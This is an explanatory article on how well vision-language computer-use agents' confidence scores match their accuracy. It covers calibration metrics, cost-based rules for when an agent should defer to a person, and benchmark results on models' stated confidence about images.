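# When should vision-language agents ask a person? Calibration of confidence in their actions

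## What do confidence and calibration mean for an agent that acts on what it sees?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, which can encode an action such as a mouse click or a movement of a robot's arm. The model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop where it receives a picture, writes an action, and then receives a new picture showing the result. These agents make mistakes, and one proposed safeguard is deferral, handing a decision to a person (or to a stronger model) when confidence in the next action falls below a threshold. Deferral helps only if the actions with low confidence are the ones likely to be wrong. A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the actions are right, so that 80% of the actions with 80% confidence turn out to be right.

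Suppose an agent is on a shop's website, and a user has told it to "cancel my headphones order". The order contains headphones and a phone case. The page shows two grey buttons, one just above the other, labelled "Cancel order" and "Cancel item". The agent has to click one, and it may not be able to undo the choice.

### From a screenshot to a click

The companies that sell such models describe the process in nearly the same terms. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer's program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request such as a left click at coordinate (512, 742). The program performs the click and sends back a screenshot, and this repeats until the model requests no more actions. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop in five steps. One reply can contain several actions, such as a click followed by typing, so Anthropic tells developers who want a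 person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action rather than before each reply.

The agent writes its click as text. In Google's *Computer use*, the model places the click on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and the developer's program scales the grid to the real screen. If the model writes x = 700 and y = 430 for a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the mouse lands at (1008, 387). *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes how open-source agents write their coordinates digit by digit. Changing one digit, from 430 to 480, would move this click 45 pixels down the screen, which could well be the distance from "Cancel order" to "Cancel item". Turning an instruction and a screenshot into coordinates is called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. Benchmarks usually count a click as right if it falls inside a box that annotators drew around the target.

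An agent can go wrong before it chooses where to click. The instruction may not make clear whether the user wants to cancel the whole order or only the headphones. *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, grades its instructions by clarity. AutoGLM, an agent that cannot ask the user questions, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of the tasks with ambiguous ones. The model may also misread the image, mistaking one label for the other or missing that a button is inactive. *HATS* (2026) lists "OK", "Confirm" and "Done" as examples of near-identical buttons with different effects. Or the model may read both labels correctly but reason badly, concluding that an order with two items needs two separate cancellations. Finally, the model may name the right button in its written reasoning but give coordinates that miss it.

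How often each of these happens depends heavily on the software. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on several benchmarks, with more than one label allowed per failure. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the rates were 82.6% for faulty reasoning about the task, 73.1% for misreading the screen and 27.5% for choosing the right target but the wrong coordinates. The rate of coordinate errors rose to 70.0% on WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small and crowded targets. Choi and colleagues also included a category for controls that stay invisible until the agent opens a menu (67.1% on OSWorld, 8.0% on WebForge). *OSReward* (2026), whose labels came from human annotators, adds memory errors, in which an agent deep into a task contradicts or repeats what it has already done.

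Most wrong clicks in grounding tests are more than a slip of a few pixels. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on five datasets and found that between about 74% and 88% of wrong clicks hit another interface element, compared with roughly 23–39% for clicks scattered at random over the screen. The most common error was a click on an element outside a zone three times the target's width and height. A click on the wrong button does something the user did not ask for, whereas a click on empty background often does nothing. In the paper's example, which is close to the shop's page, an agent that should click "Review details" clicks "Pay now".

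In the same experiments, when at least two of the ten models failed on a task, more than one of them had picked the same wrong element 55–79% of the time. Some pages seem to lead many models to the same mistake. If repeated attempts by one model also tend to repeat the same mistake, agreement between them is weaker evidence of a correct click than it appears.

Some wrong clicks have a cause outside the model. Anthropic suggests that when clicks miss by a constant offset, the developer's program is probably applying the coordinates to a display of a different size from the screenshot. In that case the model's answer was right for the screenshot it received, so no confidence score from the model can reveal the error.

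### Where a confidence score comes from

The example replies in Anthropic's and Google's documentation give coordinates for a click, but no number for how likely the click is to be right. Google's also include a sentence giving the click's purpose. A developer can get a measure of confidence in three ways. Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is what the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is, such as "90%" or "high". An internal signal is a measure that the developer computes from the model's token probabilities, hidden states or attention. A sampling signal measures how much the answers disagree when the developer runs the model several times on the same screenshot.

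Whichever the developer picks, the number is a probability of being right only under some test of what counts as right. One such test is whether the click lands inside the target's bounding box, which assumes that the instruction identifies a single target. A score could be perfectly calibrated on that test and still be 0.95 for a click on "Cancel order" when the user only wanted to remove the headphones. The problem is worse for longer tasks, because it is often unclear whether an intermediate step, such as opening the account page, counts as right.

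### Measuring calibration

Write *c* for the confidence attached to an action and *Y* for the outcome, 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* that it takes,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Researchers can't check calibration directly from a finite sample, so they group actions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct actions. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

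Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, whose version most later work follows, define it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert,$$

where bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *n* actions, with accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ.

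In a hypothetical run of 100 clicks, an agent assigns confidence 0.9 to 60 clicks and gets 42 of them right, an accuracy of 0.70. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40 and gets 20 right, an accuracy of 0.50. Both points fall below the diagonal of a reliability diagram, where accuracy equals confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 16 percentage points on average.

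ECE depends on how the predictions are binned as well as on the agent. Suppose 100 clicks at confidence 0.81 are right 71 times, and 100 clicks at 0.89 are right 99 times. With ten bins of equal width, both groups fall into the same bin, the overconfidence of the first cancels the underconfidence of the second, and the ECE is 0. With the fifteen bins that Guo and colleagues used, the groups separate and the ECE is 0.10. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the choice of bins can even change which of two methods scores better. Small samples also distort ECE. With twenty clicks in a bin at confidence 0.9, chance alone typically moves the bin's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and ECE counts that deviation as calibration error.

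The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. For the 100 clicks it comes to 0.254. That is a poor result. Overall, 62 of the clicks were right, and a score that assigned 0.62 to every click, without so much as a glance at the screen, would have earned 0.236.

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the loss comes from. Group the actions by confidence value, let *a*ₖ be the accuracy in group *k*, and let *ā* be the overall accuracy. Then

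$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration, the second (resolution) measures how well the score separates easy cases from hard ones, and the last term depends only on how often the agent is right. In the example, the three are 0.028, 0.0096 and 0.2356. The resolution is about 4% of what it would be if the score completely separated right clicks from wrong ones.

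### Calibration is not ranking

To decide which actions a person should look at, the order of the scores matters more than their size. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that order. Pick one right action and one wrong action at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0).$$

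A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example's 62 right and 38 wrong clicks make 2,356 pairs, each with one right and one wrong click. The right click has the higher confidence in 840 pairs, the wrong click has it in 360, and 1,156 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (840 + 578) / 2,356, or about 0.60. If the agent asked a person about every click with confidence below 0.7, it would ask 40 questions, 20 of them about clicks that were right, and 18 of the 38 wrong clicks would go through without a question.

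The developer could correct the overconfidence by relabeling 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.6 as 0.5, which would reduce the ECE to zero. The AUROC would not change, because the clicks would stay in the same order, and the same forty questions would catch the same twenty errors. In the extreme case, a model that gives 90% confidence for every action and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which actions to check. Conversely, a model that gives 0.99 to every right click and 0.98 to every wrong one is very overconfident if half the clicks are wrong, yet a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

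| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 clicks above | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.254 |
| The same clicks, with 0.9 relabelled 0.7 and 0.6 relabelled 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.226 |
| 0.9 on every click, 90% right | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 on 50 right clicks, 0.98 on 50 wrong ones (both in the top bin) | 0.485 | 1.00 | 0.480 |

The third row has the best Brier score of the four but is the least useful for deciding when to defer to a person. Its score is low because the agent is rarely wrong, so Brier scores from tasks of different difficulty are not comparable.

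A real agent's confidence can also be poorly calibrated and still help separate right actions from wrong ones. Li and colleagues measured the confidence of MAI-UI-8B, an open-source agent, by averaging the probability of each token it wrote. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of click tasks in professional desktop software, this score averaged 0.939, but only 49.4% of the clicks were right. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between these two averages. Yet the score's AUROC was 0.723, well above guessing. On ScreenSpot-v2, which covers everyday phone, web and desktop screens, the average confidence of 0.952 nearly matched the accuracy of 0.945. Calibration on one set of tasks therefore may not hold on another. A developer who had checked only the everyday screens would have seen little wrong, even though the score overstated accuracy by about 44 points in professional software such as Photoshop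 or AutoCAD.

For deferral, a flat score is worse than one that ranks actions well but is too high. A developer can correct the high score using a calibration set (examples with known answers that were not used in training), but cannot do the same for a flat score because it does not separate likely mistakes from correct actions. Calibration still matters for setting the threshold, because whether the agent should stop to ask depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, and a ranking alone does not give that probability.

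### From image classifiers to models that assess themselves

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a lasting research topic in machine learning. They compared LeNet, a small image classifier designed in the 1990s, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet-110 was more accurate but much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 16.53% compared with LeNet's 4.85%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its loss by raising its predicted probabilities. In one ResNet, test error fell from 29% to 27% while calibration worsened. They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out examples. It cut ResNet-110's ECE to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

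Larger models did not continue to be worse calibrated in every design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared newer image classifiers, and according to *VOLTA* (2026), two families among them, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, were accurate and well calibrated.

Researchers can also ask a language model whether its own answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "True". This probability, called P(True), is an internal signal because it comes from a token's probability and not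 from what the model writes, though Li and colleagues class it as a verbalised method. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced an answer option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration dropped, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Good calibration among the listed options had not shown whether the model could recognise that all of them were wrong. An agent may be in much the same position when it sees two buttons and neither does what the user wants.

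In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence next to its answer. To their knowledge, this was the first time a model had stated calibrated confidence in its own answers in words. The training data paired each of about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with GPT-3's answer and a target confidence, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. On a new kind of question with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence and 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153), and the token probability beat both at 0.104. Because all questions of a type had the same target confidence, the training did not teach the model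 to tell easy questions of that type from hard ones.

After learning to predict text, the models in today's agents receive further training to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, a stage that the best-calibrated models of 2022 had not gone through. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that this stage damages calibration even where it improves accuracy. It puts part of the blame on benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that a guess can only raise the score. The damage to token probabilities is one reason why researchers turned to stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the numbers such models write are better calibrated than their token probabilities but still tend to be too high. *Calibration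 as a First-Class Criterion* adds that these models give an answer more confidence when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, and an agent that rates a click it has just proposed is always rating its own answer.

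## When is it worth stopping to ask a person?

A question is worth asking when it costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is right, *L* the loss from a wrong action, *c* the cost of asking and *h* the chance that the person answers correctly. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking always costs *c*, and a wrong answer still leads to a wrong action, so the total is *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

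$$c + (1-h)L < (1-p)L, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < h - \frac{c}{L}.$$

In the shop example, suppose a wrongly cancelled order takes the user 100 minutes to sort out, a question takes the user 2 minutes to deal with, and the user names the right button 98% of the time. The threshold is then 0.98 − 2/100 = 0.96, so an agent with a 95% chance of being right should ask.

If a wrong click costs only 10 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.78, and below about 2 minutes asking is never worthwhile. Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above *h*. If the user is right 90% of the time and the agent 95%, a question makes a mistake more likely, however much is at stake. (A company may still want a person to authorise a large payment, but that is a different reason for asking.)

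The rule uses the true chance of being right, but the agent has only its confidence. Suppose its confidence is 0.97 for a kind of click that it gets right 75% of the time. The agent acts because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.96, and its expected loss is 25 minutes. If it had asked, the expected loss would have been 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4 minutes. Now suppose its confidence is 0.90 for clicks that it gets right 99% of the time. The agent asks, with an expected loss of 4 minutes, when acting would have reduced that to 1 minute.

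A wrong decision wastes *L* times the distance between the true *p* and the threshold. With these values, a needless question wastes at most 4 minutes, while a click that should have been a question can waste up to 96. Underconfidence can still waste more time in total if the agent asks about hundreds of safe clicks. Errors in confidence that don't cross the threshold waste no time. For example, a model that states 0.80 when it is right 60% of the time still asks, as it should. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for language-model agents, assuming the person is always right, and proves that expected loss increases with the size of a constant bias in the agent's probabilities.

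Current models fail to ask some useful questions and ask some needless ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had models place pieces by following a partner's instructions, which human workers had already tried to follow. On turns with images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 22.3% of the cases where the human had placed the wrong piece and 11.1% of those where the human had placed the right one. If a human's mistake is a fair sign that a question would have helped, GPT-5 failed to ask in more than three-quarters of the cases where it would have been useful, and asked unnecessarily in some others.

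### From rejecting a case to learning to defer

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read worn or badly printed characters and can reject a case, meaning they decline to classify it. He looked for the decision rule that minimises expected cost, or minimises errors for a given rejection rate. The threshold in Chow's rule depends on the costs of rejecting a case, getting it wrong and getting it right (*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, 2018). If these are *c*, *L* and 0, the machine should reject whenever its highest class probability is below 1 − *c*/*L*. Rejected cases usually go to a person. If that person is right with probability *h*, the cost of rejecting becomes *c* + (1 − *h*)*L* and the threshold becomes *h* − *c*/*L*.

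Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If the probabilities are exact, the chance that a case right at the threshold is wrong is one minus the threshold, so nobody needs to label the cases to know how many errors get through.

In practice, though, the probabilities are estimates, and Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule may then not be optimal at any threshold. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, a single threshold accepts too much of the first and rejects too much of the second. An agent would have the same problem if its confidence were too high on icons and too low on text buttons. When they classified crops in remote-sensing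 images, giving each of the five classes its own threshold improved accuracy. However, they tuned both rules on the test data, and five thresholds can always fit a dataset at least as well as one.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that interrupts its user. LookOut, a Microsoft Research program, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then prepared an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on that probability and the consequences of each option. An agent halfway through a task can seldom do nothing, so it mostly has to choose between acting and asking.

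A fixed threshold treats the person as equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also learns where the person is likely to be wrong. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send these cases to the doctor, and the system as a whole would make more mistakes. They prove that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

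To test the idea, Madras and colleagues trained a model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A second classifier with extra information stood in for the human decision-maker, and the researchers flipped its predictions for younger defendants 30% of the time to make it unreliable. This stand-in was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combinations of the two beat either alone, because the system deferred more often on older defendants. The method can exploit a difference in reliability this neat, but real people's mistakes may be harder to predict.

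Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule when all errors cost the same and asking is free: defer when the model's highest class probability is no greater than the chance that the expert is right on the same input. With a cost for asking, and writing *x* for the input, this is the earlier rule with an *h* that varies:

$$p(x) < h(x) - \frac{c}{L}.$$

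Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being right on each of two choices, both with *L* = 100 and *c* = 2. The first is whether the user wants to return the headphones or the phone case, which the user answers correctly 99% of the time. The second is which of two tax codes applies to an invoice, which the same user answers correctly 70% of the time. The agent's 80% is below the threshold of 0.97 for the return and above the threshold of 0.68 for the tax code, so it should ask about the return and choose the tax code itself.

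Learning to defer can also change what the model learns. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible answers and train it on examples of the expert's decisions, so a model of limited capacity can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. A developer who uses a commercial model through an interface usually can't retrain it this way, but can estimate *h* for different kinds of question from past answers. Those estimates can go out of date, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. People who receive many questions may also answer them less attentively.

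### What recalibration can repair

If a model states 0.97 for clicks that are right 75% of the time, a developer can learn this from a calibration set and correct the number. Platt scaling does so by fitting a logistic regression that predicts whether the action was right from the score *s*:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where *a* and *b* come from the calibration set. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes isotonic regression as the more general method, because it assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It fits a rising step function that minimises the squared difference from the outcomes (*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) sets out both methods). Either could turn the 0.97 into 0.75. The agent would then ask, and save the user 21 minutes per click on average.

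Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can move right actions above wrong ones that scored higher, just as relabelling the 100 clicks could not. Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the order of the scores, and isotonic regression at most merges neighbouring scores into ties. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared three image classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong ones. Temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the distance from the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging changes the order of the scores.

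Whether recalibration changes decisions depends on how the developer sets the threshold. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested Platt scaling on 88 combinations of model and data source. Platt scaling changed no decisions when the threshold was chosen to accept the top 80% of scores on clean development data. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, it cut the error rate among accepted inputs from 7.9% to 5.4% in one set of results. The rule *h* − *c*/*L* also sets the threshold at a fixed probability, so agents that use it need calibrated confidence scores.

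Those 100 clicks (42 of 60 right at confidence 0.9, and 20 of 40 right at 0.6) show how much each kind of improvement is worth. Suppose a wrong click loses 10 minutes, *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.98. The threshold is then 0.78, and each question loses an expected 2.2 minutes.

| How the agent decides | Questions | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every click | 0 | 380 |
| Uses the original scores | 40 | 268 |
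| Uses recalibrated scores (0.7 and 0.5) | 100 | 220 |
| Uses a score that separates right from wrong clicks perfectly | 38 | 84 |

Recalibration saves 48 minutes, but only because the agent now asks about everything, which it could do without a confidence score. Most of the possible saving requires a score that better ranks actions by how likely they are to be correct.

A score is useful for deferral if it picks out a sizeable group of actions that are safe to take without asking. With the original values (*L* = 100), "safe" means right more than 96% of the time. The score must also be accurate near the threshold, though it can be badly off elsewhere. A low ECE doesn't guarantee accuracy there, because ECE averages over the whole range. Checking accuracy near the threshold takes a lot of data. With 100 examples near 0.96, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points,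 and reducing that to half a point takes about 1,500 examples. Some methods instead choose the threshold to give a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

### Clarifying the request or taking over the action

Low confidence doesn't show what kind of help the agent needs. The agent in the shop may give "Cancel order" a 50% chance because the user's request was vague, because the screenshot is too blurred to read, or because the buttons are so small that it often misses them. The user can clear up a vague request with a short answer. If the screenshot is blurred, the agent may need only a sharper one. If the agent often misses the buttons, telling it which one to press won't help much.

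*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives these situations different procedures. If a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one but doesn't make clear which, the agent sends a short question with fixed options, then finishes the task itself. If the agent lacks evidence or authority, it abstains and passes the case to a suitable person. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, also distinguishes between recognising that an instruction lacks information and recognising that the agent cannot do the task with its available observations and actions.

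A model can try to report the two kinds of doubt separately. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had text-based agents rate their confidence in the next action and the incompleteness of the request, each from 0 to 1. The agents had to ask for clarification when they rated incompleteness at 0.5 or above. Half the tasks had missing details. Averaged over five models, the separate ratings identified incomplete requests better than a single confidence number did, but the models varied widely. In the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%, so a separate incompleteness rating is of little use with a model that seldom gives a high one.

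Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, instead compute the split from the agent's probabilities. A model proposes *K* interpretations of the user's goal and, for each, a distribution *p*ₖ over the next action. With *p̄* as the average of these distributions and *H* as entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is,

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt about the goal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt that remains}}.$$

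Suppose a request has two interpretations, and the agent is certain that "Cancel order" is the right button under one and "Cancel item" under the other. The average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. All of that uncertainty is about the goal, so the agent asks the user. If the labels are unreadable and both interpretations give 50–50, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it is about the goal, so the agent gathers more evidence. The agent's confidence in either button is 0.5 in both cases.

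Agents may be able to find most missing information without asking the user. Across 19,022 steps from simulated retail and airline customer service, the same paper attributes 89.1% of the missing information to facts that the agent could check and 10.9% to the user's wishes. These agents used text and database tools, so the shares may differ for agents that work from screenshots. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applies a similar threshold rule to looking things up. A model should retrieve a document when its accuracy with the document, discounted for the delay, is at least as high as its accuracy without it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out how many failed searches an agent should accept before it asks a person. In its example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

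Handing the whole decision to a person can also waste information the agent has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a model that reads a patient's vital signs and a doctor who can take the medical history. If each case goes to one or the other, overall accuracy is only a weighted average of the model's and the doctor's. A model that receives the history from the doctor can use both kinds of information and do better.

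That works only if the agent can act on the answer. Let *q* be the chance that it acts correctly once it has the right answer. If a wrong answer always leads to a wrong action, the expected loss from clarification is *c* + (1 − *hq*)*L*, and the threshold for asking drops to *hq* − *c*/*L*. With *L* = 100, *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.98, the expected loss is about 5 minutes if *q* is 0.99 and about 14 if *q* is 0.90. Suppose a person who takes over needs 10 minutes and also gets it right 98% of the time, for an expected loss of 12 minutes. Clarification is then better than takeover when *q* is 0.99 but worse when *q* is 0.90.

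## How closely does the confidence a model states match its accuracy on images?

The model's stated confidence is the easiest estimate of *p* to use in these rules, because a developer can get it from any commercial model without token probabilities or repeated runs. Most of the evidence on whether to trust it comes from questions about images, since their answers are easy to mark right or wrong. That evidence may not apply to an agent's confidence in its clicks.

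Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, ran one of the earliest tests, in December 2023. They showed GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 39 photographs taken in Japan and asked the models to count objects or name places and to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time, with an average confidence of 62.6%. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.4%. GPT-4V counted one octopus when shown five, and stated 100% confidence in that answer.

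Each question was asked only once. With 39 images, chance typically moves the accuracy by 8 points, so GPT-4V's gap of 11 points could be partly due to chance, but Gemini's gap of 38 is too large for chance to explain. Later studies confirmed that most models state too much confidence about images, and found that OpenAI's next few models were much worse calibrated than GPT-4V had seemed.

### Fourteen models on four kinds of task

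Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, sorting models into three categories. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Text-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Visual-reasoning models, here only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also work with the image itself as they reason.

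The tasks covered image understanding across many academic subjects (MMMU-Pro), video (VideoMMMU), facts about things in pictures (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision). The model was prompted to reason step by step, then give its answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. In the main scenario, the question was text accompanying the image. In another, the question was part of the image, and in a third, the same problem was presented once as an image and once as text.

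The table gives the lowest and highest value in each category for the main scenario, with ten answer options for MMMU-Pro.

| Measure and benchmark | Visual reasoning (2 models) | Text reasoning (3–4 models) | Instruction-tuned (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, MMMU-Pro | 0.047–0.174 | 0.245–0.433 | 0.321–0.594 |
| ECE, Visual SimpleQA | 0.069–0.085 | 0.145–0.476 | 0.226–0.603 |
| ECE, MathVision | 0.111–0.327 | 0.427–0.598 | 0.535–0.793 |
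| ECE, MathVista | 0.242–0.388 | 0.438–0.475 | 0.418–0.518 |
| AUROC, MMMU-Pro | 0.790–0.800 | 0.638–0.705 | 0.534–0.689 |
| AUROC, Visual SimpleQA | 0.844–0.859 | 0.734–0.795 | 0.564–0.785 |
| AUROC, MathVision | 0.724–0.822 | 0.574–0.757 | 0.497–0.674 |
| AUROC, MathVista | 0.575–0.586 | 0.578–0.625 | 0.564–0.648 |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4.1 answered 65.0% of questions correctly and had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the instruction-tuned models, 0.321. If nearly all of this calibration error is overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 97%. Its AUROC was 0.689, at which an agent would let many mistakes through or ask many needless questions.

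o3 did far better, with an ECE of 0.047 and an AUROC of 0.800. This isn't just because it is more accurate. On the hardest part of the video benchmark, o3, o1 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, at 41.7%, 40.3% and 40.8%, but their ECEs were 0.092, 0.470 and 0.549.

MathVista is the exception, with no model's AUROC above 0.65. o3 scored 0.586 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.632, even though o3's ECE was half as large. o3's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it was a slightly less reliable guide to which answers were wrong.

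### Is reasoning the reason?

*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark with a different set of image questions, supports o3's lead in calibration. Models stated their confidence in a second turn, after choosing an option. GPT-4.1 stated 96.8% confidence on average and had an ECE of 48.2%. o3 was the most accurate model in the test but stated an average of only 56.7%, with an ECE of 17.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 28.5%.

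Showing that reasoning caused the improvement is harder. o3 and o4-mini are closed models from a single company, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot examine why the two models do better. Kimi-VL, an open model, allows a closer comparison because it comes in instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same size. The reasoning version had a lower ECE on MMMU-Pro (0.433 against 0.492), but a higher one on Visual SimpleQA (0.476 against 0.421) and on the perception part of the video benchmark (0.343 against 0.203).

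Reasoning can also change which confidence signal a developer should use. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning made the token probabilities of open models less well calibrated in most settings. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, their ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of another signal, the agreement between repeatedly sampled answers, in all sixteen model-dataset pairs that allowed a comparison.

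### When the question or the problem becomes an image

An agent that works from screenshots has to read text from an image, which makes the other two scenarios relevant. With the MMMU-Pro question inside the image, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.5% and its ECE rose from 0.321 to 0.373. For o3, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 67.6% and ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.077. The AUROC of both models barely changed, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but it did not fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

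The third scenario used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same chess position, graph or mathematical function as an image and as text. Most models were worse calibrated on images. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.216 on images and 0.131 on text, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's was 0.431 on images and 0.200 on text. o3 seemed to be better calibrated on images, with an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.081 on text.

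However, o3's AUROC was lower on images than on text (0.751 against 0.933), and thirteen of the fourteen models ranked their answers better when the problem came as text. Part of this gap comes from combining mathematics and games in one score. In text form, the strongest models solve nearly all the mathematics problems and fail many of the chess ones, so a model gets a high AUROC just by stating less confidence about chess. Within the games category, o3's AUROC was 0.802 on images and 0.857 on text, a smaller gap that ECE alone would not reveal.

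### What prompting changed

Xuan and colleagues also tried a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then solves the problem and states a final confidence that takes the first rating into account. On IsoBench's images, the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL 72B's ECE from 0.431 to 0.365 and the 7B version's from 0.467 to 0.424. The larger model's accuracy also rose by 3.3 points. If its ECE mostly reflects overconfidence, about half of the improvement came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower stated confidence.

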